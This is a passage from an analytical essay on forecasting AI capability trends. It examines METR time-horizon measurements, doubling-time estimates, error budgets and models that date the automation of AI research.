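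METR researchers replied in the comments that their method is already close to the marginal definition. They fit their curve to the results of all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, without estimating the difficulty of individual tasks, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. Correcting for that variation again would count it twice. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to describe METR's figures as typical horizons, though he doubted that they were marginal ones either.

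A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target, and had built a similar model. His 80% horizons for the best recent models were twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times are estimates. Moss used one measure of spread for all tasks, so a bad estimate of a task's length looks like unusual difficulty and lowers the marginal horizon. The statistician treated timed and estimated tasks separately, and defined the horizon on timed tasks only. Moss found this explanation plausible and concluded that estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

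METR's March note allows a more direct check through local regression, one of its alternative methods. This method assumes no formula for the curve and averages the results on tasks of similar length, so it estimates success on a random task. For Opus 4.6, METR's adjusted figure from this method implies an unadjusted 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, almost the same as the 70 minutes from the logistic curve. Moss's figure of six minutes is for a slightly older model, but a tenfold error should still have shown up in this comparison. His distinction is correct, and any statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty has to account for it. The factor of ten probably comes from errors in the human times, and a factor of two in either direction is a better allowance.

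### The case for a 50% bar

Marcus objected that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling only at the 50% level. His objection matters most for work that nobody checks, which often needs a much higher success rate. A 50% horizon of 16 hours is not enough by itself to judge whether a model is reliable enough for such work. With a slope of 0.6, it corresponds to a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

The statistical case for keeping the 50% horizon is that the problems discussed above affect it least. It does not depend on whether a task is typical or random, a few unfair tasks barely change it, and METR's alternative curves differ less at 50% than at 80%. According to METR, errors in human times had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but lowered the 80% horizons of all models. As long as the slope is stable, horizons at every level double at the same rate, so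 a forecaster can fit the trend at 50% and convert the result to other levels.

A 50% success rate also has practical value when results are quick to check. If a person can check the result of a two-hour task in 15 minutes and redoes the failures from the start, delegating the task takes an average of 75 minutes of human time instead of 120.

The argument for using the 50% horizon weakens as models near a test's ceiling, because the test may give only a lower bound for the 50% horizon while still having enough tasks to measure the 80% horizon. For the newest models on an ageing test, the 80% horizon may therefore be better to track, provided the forecaster compares only figures produced by the same method.

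### When length hardly predicts success

All of these conversions require success to fall clearly as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026, revised July), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in ordinary office work. They took 6,648 tasks that were at least partly textual from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and wrote up to two concrete examples of each. Five of 41 AI models attempted each example. People with experience of the job reported how long the task takes and rated the responses from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. 60% of the responses scored 7 or more, which meant they were usable without edits.

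A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of a usable response by only 0.27, which lowers its probability by about 6.6 percentage points around the average. That is a slope of 0.08 per doubling of length, a seventh of the shared slope on METR's tasks. The slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of the occupational groups.

With such a flat curve, modest progress produces a very short doubling time. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. Dividing that gain by the slope of 0.08 gives 5.4 doublings in about 15 months, or one every 2.8 months, close to the 2.7 months that Mertens and colleagues report. With METR's slope of 0.58, the same gain would be three quarters of a doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months.

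Horizons mean little on a curve this flat. If the pooled fit measures time in minutes, as the average success rate implies, the 50% horizon for all 41 models combined is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is less than three seconds. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds, or about two percentage points, would change the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The curve could be so flat partly because the raters' reports of task length contain errors, which flatten a curve. Such errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a sevenfold flattening would require their variance to be roughly six times that of the real differences in length. The scoring method could also contribute, because raters judge a piece of text, whereas METR mostly uses programs that check whether a solution works. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may reflect how many steps in a task depend on earlier ones. A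 long report can consist of many separate parts, while one early mistake in a long programming task can ruin the rest. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found a low correlation between human time and success on tasks about understanding videos.

The study supports the idea that slopes stay stable as models improve. The slope was 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length for the best models of 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for those of 2025, so newer models had gained about equally at all lengths. The slope varied more with model size. It was 0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters and 0.23 for smaller ones, because the larger models' advantage was greatest on short tasks. A slope measured on one kind of work may therefore hold from year to year, but these results don't show that it carries over to another kind of work.

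For work of this type, forecasting the success rate at a fixed task length is more informative than forecasting a horizon. The success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate this trend to success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, and regard the projection as an upper bound because progress may slow. Their 2.7-month doubling time describes the same progress, so it is not evidence that AI is improving faster at office work than at METR's software tasks.

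## Fitting the trend and judging whether the doubling time is stable

If the slope of the success curve stays constant, a forecaster can use the growth of the 50% horizon alone. METR's recent estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days, depending mainly on how far back the fitted data go. A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

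### Fitting a line to the record-setting models

METR keeps only the models that had the longest measured horizon when they came out. It takes the logarithm of each horizon and fits a straight line against release date by ordinary least squares:

log2(horizon) = c + (release date / doubling time)

The constant c sets the level of the line. A straight line on this scale represents exponential growth, and its slope is the number of doublings per day.

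Seven record-setting models have horizons on both of METR's older task sets, in figures that METR published in January 2026, before it corrected its regularisation mistake:

| Model | Release | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 5 |
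| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

A line through the TH1 column gives a doubling time of 165 days, and a line through the TH1.1 column gives 131 days. Both match METR's estimates for models since 2023, although METR included a few more models.

Restricting the fit to record-setters suits a forecast of what the best available AI will be able to do, but it also favors models whose horizons were overestimated by chance. Suppose five equally capable models had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The longest of the five measured horizons would be about 0.6 doublings too long on average. The real excess is smaller, because the models attempt the same tasks and share much of the error. A constant excess would not affect the growth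 rate, but a growing excess would steepen the trend. The excess would grow if METR tested more models each year, or if measurements became noisier near the ceiling, so the fit is worth repeating with all the leading developers' models.

Gaps in the data can have the opposite effect. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and its page of current measurements listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. If METR doesn't test a record-setting model, the chart shows the gain only when METR tests a later model.

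### Separating the tasks, the models and the window

METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. Its January 2026 update compared the two task sets over three periods, with 95% intervals for some of the estimates:

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
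| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the task set shortened the doubling time by about a fifth in both of the later periods. METR's two fits used slightly different sets of models, but fitting the seven models above under both task sets gives the same change, so the new tasks account for nearly all of it. The new tasks lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions and raised those of the newest models, which made the trend line steeper.

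The doubling time estimated from models released since 2019 barely changed between TH1 and TH1.1. METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it reused their TH1 horizons. Those three models have the release dates furthest from the average, so they largely determine the slope of the long trend.

The 131-day estimate lies just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR's intervals describe how much the estimate could change with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, so a change that almost reaches the edge of the interval is large, and the estimate's position inside it is less reassuring than it seems.

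The choice of window affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On TH1.1, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Dropping just the two versions of GPT-4 from the seven models cuts it from 131 days to 90. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the record on TH1.1 rose from 3.5 minutes to 5, or half a doubling in 14 months. It then doubled 3.6 times in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A window that starts with GPT-4o gives a shorter doubling time because it excludes the slow period before this fast growth.

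For much of that fast stretch, task horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks are barely harder for AI models. A modest gain in ability could therefore have produced a large part of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range, and a line fitted to only the last four models gives a doubling time of 120 days. However, four models over nine months is very little data.

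But some of the speed-up is real. If horizons had kept doubling every 196 days after GPT-4o, Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of about 36 minutes on TH1.1, a ninth of what METR measured. On TH1, which doesn't include the new tasks, it would have had a horizon of 67 minutes, less than a quarter of the measured 289. Task-sampling noise would have to affect the two models very differently to produce gaps that large.

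A single new model can also change the estimated doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which had set the record two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. With Opus 4.6 added at 12 hours, the line through the models since GPT-4o gives a doubling time of 91 days, almost the same as before. The bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, gives 102 days, and the top, 66 hours, gives 75. The newest model has a lot of influence on the slope because it lies at the end of the line, and it is also the model METR can measure least precisely.

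The latest estimate changes the tasks, the models and the window all at once. In Faisal's account of the November 2026 results on TH2, from Kinniment and colleagues, horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slower than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the comparison does not show that growth has slowed. A forecaster with the underlying data can separate the three effects by changing one thing at a time:

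1. Fit the same models on the old tasks and on the new tasks.
2. Keep one task set and add the new models.
3. Keep both fixed and move the start date forward, dropping one early model at a time.

If the third step changes the result a lot, as it does on TH1.1, the forecast should include several doubling times instead of one with a narrow interval.

### Errors that change the rate

A shared error adds the same constant to the logarithm of every horizon, which shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. That is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

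An error does change the rate if it grows or shrinks with the release date. Newer models' horizons depend on longer tasks, so any bias in human times that varies with task length will change the rate. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the untested possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

On TH1.1, the record rose by 7.7 doublings in the 1,059 days between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, or one every 138 days. If stronger testers had halved the recorded times of tasks around Opus 4.6's horizon and left the short tasks unaffected, the true rise would be 8.7 doublings and the doubling time would be 122 days. METR's rough 30% reduction for the best models would instead lengthen the doubling time to 148 days if it left GPT-4 unchanged.

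Both changes are small compared with the effect of the window. A forecaster who has time for only one check on the growth rate is best off varying the start date. Ceilings and disputed scores also mainly affect the newest models, and a horizon of 11 hours or 270 hours for the last model would change the slope of the trend line far more than either bias in human times.

### Exponential, accelerating or slowing

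An exponential trend assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR's case for it is mostly empirical. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. With data only from the early part of such a curve, small measurement differences lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop.

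There are two main arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The first is that AI models now do part of the work of improving AI, so each generation may speed up the next. The second is that very long tasks may require few abilities beyond those needed for long ones. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year project, so later doublings may need smaller gains in ability than earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian's results don't rule this out, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond 30 hours.

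The argument for a slowdown concerns how developers spend their computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizable fraction of computing costs. A developer that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50% increases spending on it 50-fold, on top of any growth in the total budget. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the budget.

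Tenfold growth a year is one doubling every 110 days, the same as the November figure, so the predicted return to threefold growth had not yet appeared in the trend. A fit that covers a longer period could still hide a recent slowdown.

A second source of progress, better base models, may also have taken over. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its base models predict text before the later training that includes reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the results changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. That fits the view that reinforcement learning and other later training drove most of the gains up to late 2025, but it also means that a slowdown in gains from later training need not slow overall progress. The evidence is tentative, since the philosopher Toby Ord worries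 that the shape of the series is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text.

Moss tested the curves directly in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He fitted four shapes to the TH1.1 results, using one statistical model for all the tasks and AI models:

- The linear curve has ability rising steadily, which means exponential growth in horizons.
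- The quadratic curve lets the growth of ability speed up.
- The power-law curve allows growth to speed up or slow down.
- The saturating curve levels off.

All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. His exponential version had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's 131 days. The forecasts were far apart:

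| Curve | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

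The first two curves give dates that differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. Moss notes that the intervals are also too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

The gaps between these dates are more useful than the dates themselves. At 4.3 months per doubling, the five-hour horizon of late 2025 would reach a working month (167 hours) in about September 2027, a year before his exponential date. He may have counted all 720 hours in a month, or started from a lower horizon.

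METR's preference for an exponential is compatible with this result. The linear trend that METR rejected adds a fixed amount of time each year, whereas the curve Moss calls linear is the one METR calls exponential. METR's comparison also used data back to 2019. A METR researcher replied to Moss that the other shapes would probably fit the earlier models badly, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older models, the four scores moved closer together, to within about three points, but all the smooth curves fit poorly around a visible kink before the newer models.

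A single change of pace would produce a kink of that kind, and Moss said he would have liked to try two straight lines meeting around the release of OpenAI's o1. Two straight lines would imply steady growth at the recent rate. If the quadratic curve is right, the same bend is part of a continuing acceleration, and if the argument about reinforcement learning is right, it is temporary. Moss found some evidence against the extremes, since the power-law fit gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but he could not estimate that date from the data.

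An exponential with a range of growth rates is adequate for forecasting one or two doublings ahead, because all the curves have to fit the recent models' results. Further ahead, the choice of curve depends mainly on the forecaster's view of what drives progress, and the interval from any one fit doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve is right.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

All of these descriptions assume a scale whose units always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such units, so nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, or even that one model was a bigger improvement than another.

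Suppose three models come out a year apart with 50% horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, and the slope of their success curves is 0.6. The results support three different descriptions:

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | Accelerating |
| Horizon in doublings | 0 | 2 | 4 | Steady |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 77% | 92% | Slowing |

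No fact about the models determines which row shows their real rate of improvement. METR's logarithmic scale is useful in practice because past results lie near a straight line on it, even though successive doublings in task horizon are not equal gains in ability.

Forecasts of horizons are meaningful despite Lewis's objection. "The 50% horizon will reach 167 hours by June 2027" is a claim about tasks and success rates that a test can show to be wrong. But the objection weakens the reason for expecting the line to stay straight, because the straightness depends on the tasks and the scale as well as on the models. The objection is more serious for claims that AI is improving twice as fast as before, which hold only if a point gained at the top of an index is worth as much as one gained lower down.

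### Other evidence of a change of pace

Epoch AI tested several measures for acceleration and found it on three, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, so they suit reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked to improve models' performance in them. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools. That could mean that progress has not sped up outside the areas developers target. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a real change. METR's tasks are mostly software work that programs can score, the kind of work where Epoch did find acceleration. The post-2024 doubling time therefore may not apply to work whose quality is hard to check.

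The strongest claim of a recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The report estimates that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

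The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

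The case for a faster pace depends partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that accepts METR's conclusion, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. It argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the recent ones. Outsiders cannot test those models. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That judgement rests partly on evidence that readers cannot check.

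Public horizons do not show a change of that size. In the earlier period of METR's comparison, March 2024 to October 2025, horizons on TH1.1 doubled about every 89 days. If horizon growth had sped up in proportion to the index, horizons would now double every 47 days, and a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would have become about 270 hours by September. In the TH2 results that Faisal relays, recent models have horizons of about a work week. Internal models may be well ahead of public ones, and Anthropic's index may not convert into horizons at a constant rate. For a forecast of public models, the 1.9 is better used to widen the range towards faster growth than to multiply the growth rate.

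Other ways of measuring horizons support exponential growth more clearly than any one rate. *BRIDGE* (2026), a statistical method that uses AI models' performance on tasks to infer how long those tasks take people, gives a doubling time of about six months. That is close to METR's long-run figure but much longer than its figure since 2024. Horizons measured without written reasoning could help show how much of the growth comes from letting models reason at length. But the estimate for GPT-6 Astra depends on assumed failures, so a trend that ends with Astra partly reflects that assumption.

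### From 12 hours to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours would require a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings (log2(13.9)). Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time gives a wait of 338 days at the fastest of METR's rates and 745 days at the slowest.

The TH2 results allow a second calculation with a later starting date. If "about a work week" means 40 hours, and GPT-6 Astra had that horizon when it was released on 3 September 2026, only 2.1 more doublings are needed.

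| Doubling time | Basis | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | TH1.1, models since 2024 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 110 days | TH1.1 and TH2 | March 2027 | April 2027 |
| 131 days | TH1.1, models since 2023 | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | February 2028 | October 2027 |

The later start narrows the range of dates from 13 months to seven, because less of the forecast depends on the growth rate. It does not similarly reduce the effect of errors in the starting horizon. If the true starting horizon is half the estimate, every date is later by one doubling time, or between three and six and a half months.

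The September result also provides a modest test of the rates. Growth from 12 hours to 40 in 210 days is one doubling every 121 days. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 8 hours instead of 12, as several of the corrected estimates suggest, the doubling time would be 90 days. A comparison between two models on different tasks cannot distinguish between these doubling times.

Extended to September 2026, the line through all seven older models gives a horizon of 21 hours, while the line that leaves out the two GPT-4 versions gives 66 hours. The reported 40 hours is almost midway between them on a logarithmic scale and within a factor of two of both, so it gives little reason to prefer either line. A doubling time of about 110 days is a sensible central value for the next year, with 89 and 131 days as plausible alternatives. The 196-day doubling time fits the models released since 2024 poorly, so it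 is better used as a scenario in which growth returns to its older pace.

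## Turning the trend and its errors into a forecast

A forecast of next year's horizon can be about either the underlying horizon or the number reported from a named test. The underlying horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the best model would complete half the time on a test with unlimited tasks and no errors. Someone deciding on safeguards needs the underlying horizon, but a forecast can only be checked against a reported number. That number will also be affected by the noise, ceiling and delays of a future measurement.

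Reporting delays alone can lower the longest horizon on METR's chart. METR warns that it may have no measurement of a model for some time after its release. If it publishes each result two months after release and horizons double every four months, the longest horizon on the chart at the end of the year will be about 30% shorter than that of the best model then available.

The choice of tasks can make a much larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's, which are less precisely specified, would be over 100 hours by the same date. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, so the first forecast is at least 20 times the second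 if Cotra's is taken as 100 hours. Both could be right because they cover different kinds of tasks.

A forecaster should therefore name the task set and the success rate, and say how cheating runs count. They should also state whether the deadline applies to a model's release or to the publication of its result, and whether unreleased models count. If models may reach the test's ceiling, the forecast needs a rule for results such as "at least 16 hours".

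### An error budget in doublings

Errors in a horizon multiply, so it is easiest to combine them on a scale of doublings, where they add. If the errors are independent, their variances add too:

variance after T years = (starting error)² + (rate error × T)² + (future measurement error)²

The starting error can be estimated from the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The upper limit is 4.3 times the lower limit, so the interval spans 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, which makes the standard deviation 0.54 doublings. If next year's test is about as precise, its measurement error will also be about 0.54 doublings.

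The estimated doubling times of 89 and 196 days correspond to 4.1 and 1.9 doublings a year. If these rates bound an 80% range, which spans 2.56 standard deviations, the central rate is three doublings a year and the standard deviation is about 0.875. The 80% is a judgement, since the two figures come from different periods rather than a random sample of possible growth rates.

| | After one year | After two years |
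|---|---|---|
| Starting error | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Error from the growth rate | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Future measurement error | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Total for the reported number | 1.16 | 1.91 |
| Total for the underlying horizon | 1.03 | 1.83 |
| Share of the reported number's variance due to measurement | 43% | 16% |

Three doublings from the five-hour horizon of late 2025 give a central forecast of 40 hours after one year. The 80% interval for the reported number extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.49 doublings, on either side. That is a factor of 2.8, so the interval runs from 14 to 112 hours. For the underlying horizon, it runs from 16 to 100 hours. After two years, the central forecast is 320 hours, and the interval for the reported number is about 59 to 1,740 hours.

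These ranges assume a test with enough long tasks. About 87% of the one-year distribution lies above 16 hours, where METR considers TH1.1 unreliable, so TH1.1 will probably give only a lower bound. If a test near its ceiling still gave an estimate, that estimate would be noisier. With an interval as wide as that of Opus 4.6, the future measurement error would be 0.93 doublings and the one-year total would be 1.39.

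Better measurement is more worthwhile for the one-year forecast than for the two-year forecast. Halving both measurement errors, which takes about four times as many independent tasks, would lower the budget's one-year total from 1.16 to 0.95, but the two-year total only from 1.91 to 1.79. For the two-year forecast, it is more useful to find out whether the growth rate is nearer two doublings a year or four.

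### Errors that move together

The calculation assumes all three errors are independent. They probably aren't if the same test measures both the old model and the new one, because the two scores then share some errors, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

If the two measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5, their combined variance halves, and the one-year total for the reported number falls from 1.16 to 1.03. With a perfect correlation, only the error in the growth rate remains, and the total is 0.875. The total for the underlying horizon is 1.03 at every correlation, because an error in measuring today's level carries over to the forecast and no second error cancels it. At correlations above 0.5, the reported number is easier to predict than the underlying horizon. A forecaster can have a good record at predicting METR's results while being wrong by a constant factor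 about what the models can do.

A new task set removes much of this connection, so when a forecast is made on TH1.1 and checked on TH2, the two measurement errors should be mostly independent.

The forecast is also less certain because the newest model often supplies the starting level and strongly influences the fitted growth rate. If its measured horizon is too long by chance, the forecaster starts too high and extrapolates too fast. A correlation of 0.5 between those two errors would raise the original one-year total from 1.16 to 1.35, and the two-year total from 1.91 to 2.14. Starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model's measurement reduces the problem, because the line averages over several models.

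The simplest way to account for all these connections is by simulation. In each simulation, the forecaster resamples the tasks, recalculates every model's horizon, refits the trend and extends it to the target date. The starting level and the growth rate come from the same resampled data, so the simulation preserves their correlation.

### Room for a change of trend

Even that simulation's interval is too narrow if every run fits the same kind of line to the same period. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time on TH1.1 since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies a standard deviation of only 0.29 doublings a year, a third of the error in the budget. METR's interval excludes both the 89-day and the 196-day estimates because it assumes that the chosen period and the straight line are right.

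A forecaster can include other scenarios by giving each one a probability and drawing that share of the simulations from it. Suppose the budget above gets 80%, and a scenario in which horizons grow twice as fast gets 20%. METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has recently risen 1.9 times as fast is a reason to include such a scenario. The 80% interval for the one-year forecast then widens from 14–112 hours to about 16–330 hours, and the median rises from 40 hours to 51. The added scenario mostly affects the upper end, which matters most to a forecaster preparing for early arrival. A slow scenario needs less extra weight here because the budget already includes the 196-day doubling time.

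The shape of the curve matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. If the first doubling takes 122 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, horizons double 3.4 times in the first year, compared with three times if the doubling time stays constant. By the end of the second year they have doubled 8.7 times instead of six, and after 1,220 days they are infinite. One year of data would hardly distinguish this curve from one with a constant doubling time, because the gap of 0.4 doublings is smaller than the measurement error.

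Cotra gives a reason to expect such a curve. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, but they can divide up a month-long project, and year-long projects nearly always have smaller milestones. If AI agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, they might make steady progress on projects of any size by assigning parts to one another. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her argument supports giving some weight to accelerating growth, but it doesn't establish how much.

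### From a horizon to a date for automated research

Many forecasters want to know when AI will automate AI research. To get a date from the horizon trend, they must also choose how long a horizon would be sufficient. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this in the AI Futures Model, which it launched in December 2025. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's horizons to set the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) that this milestone requires.

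AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how a forecast's inputs affect its date. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his median for the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland used a doubling time of 4.5 months, and his median date moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

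Assuming a constant growth rate shows roughly how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and reaching 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings. At four months each, that takes until about September 2029. Requiring a horizon of three work years instead of one would add 1.6 doublings, or six months, and a doubling time of 5.5 months would add 16 months. Kokotajlo's actual median is more than a year earlier than September 2029, which is possible because the model lets horizon growth accelerate.

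That acceleration is hard to estimate. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that the parameter controlling it could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers horizons too poorly defined to settle its value, and built a model that does not use them. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and two main equations:

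growth of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

log-odds of f = v × [log(C × S) − log(E)]

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so a larger f concentrates their labour and speeds up research. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises with capability.

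A calculation with central inputs illustrates how the equations produce a date. If AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, the log-odds would have to rise by 5.1 to reach 99%. With 1/v at 2.85, also the middle of its range, that requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 14.6. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which together add 2.6 to that logarithm each year. At constant rates, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The full simulation lets the rates change, and its median is in 2032.

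A forecast that leaves out horizons is still uncertain. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses, and his range for 1/v means going from 50% to 73% automation could take a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute. His assumptions are also deliberately conservative, since automation never reaches 100%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts less dependent on horizons, acknowledging that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version with Kokotajlo's medians, uplift is now 2, the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow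 from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or until about May 2028.

The required level matters less here than for horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. But the starting level is harder to measure. Based on a METR study of developers, Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting there would delay the date to about spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified model before choosing his uplift inputs. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed for unknown errors in a more useful way. He lowered the model's 70% probability of an Automated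 Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% probability by January 2035 to 80%.

### The forecasts after METR's visit to Anthropic

The group revised its forecasts again on 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

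Their new target was the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
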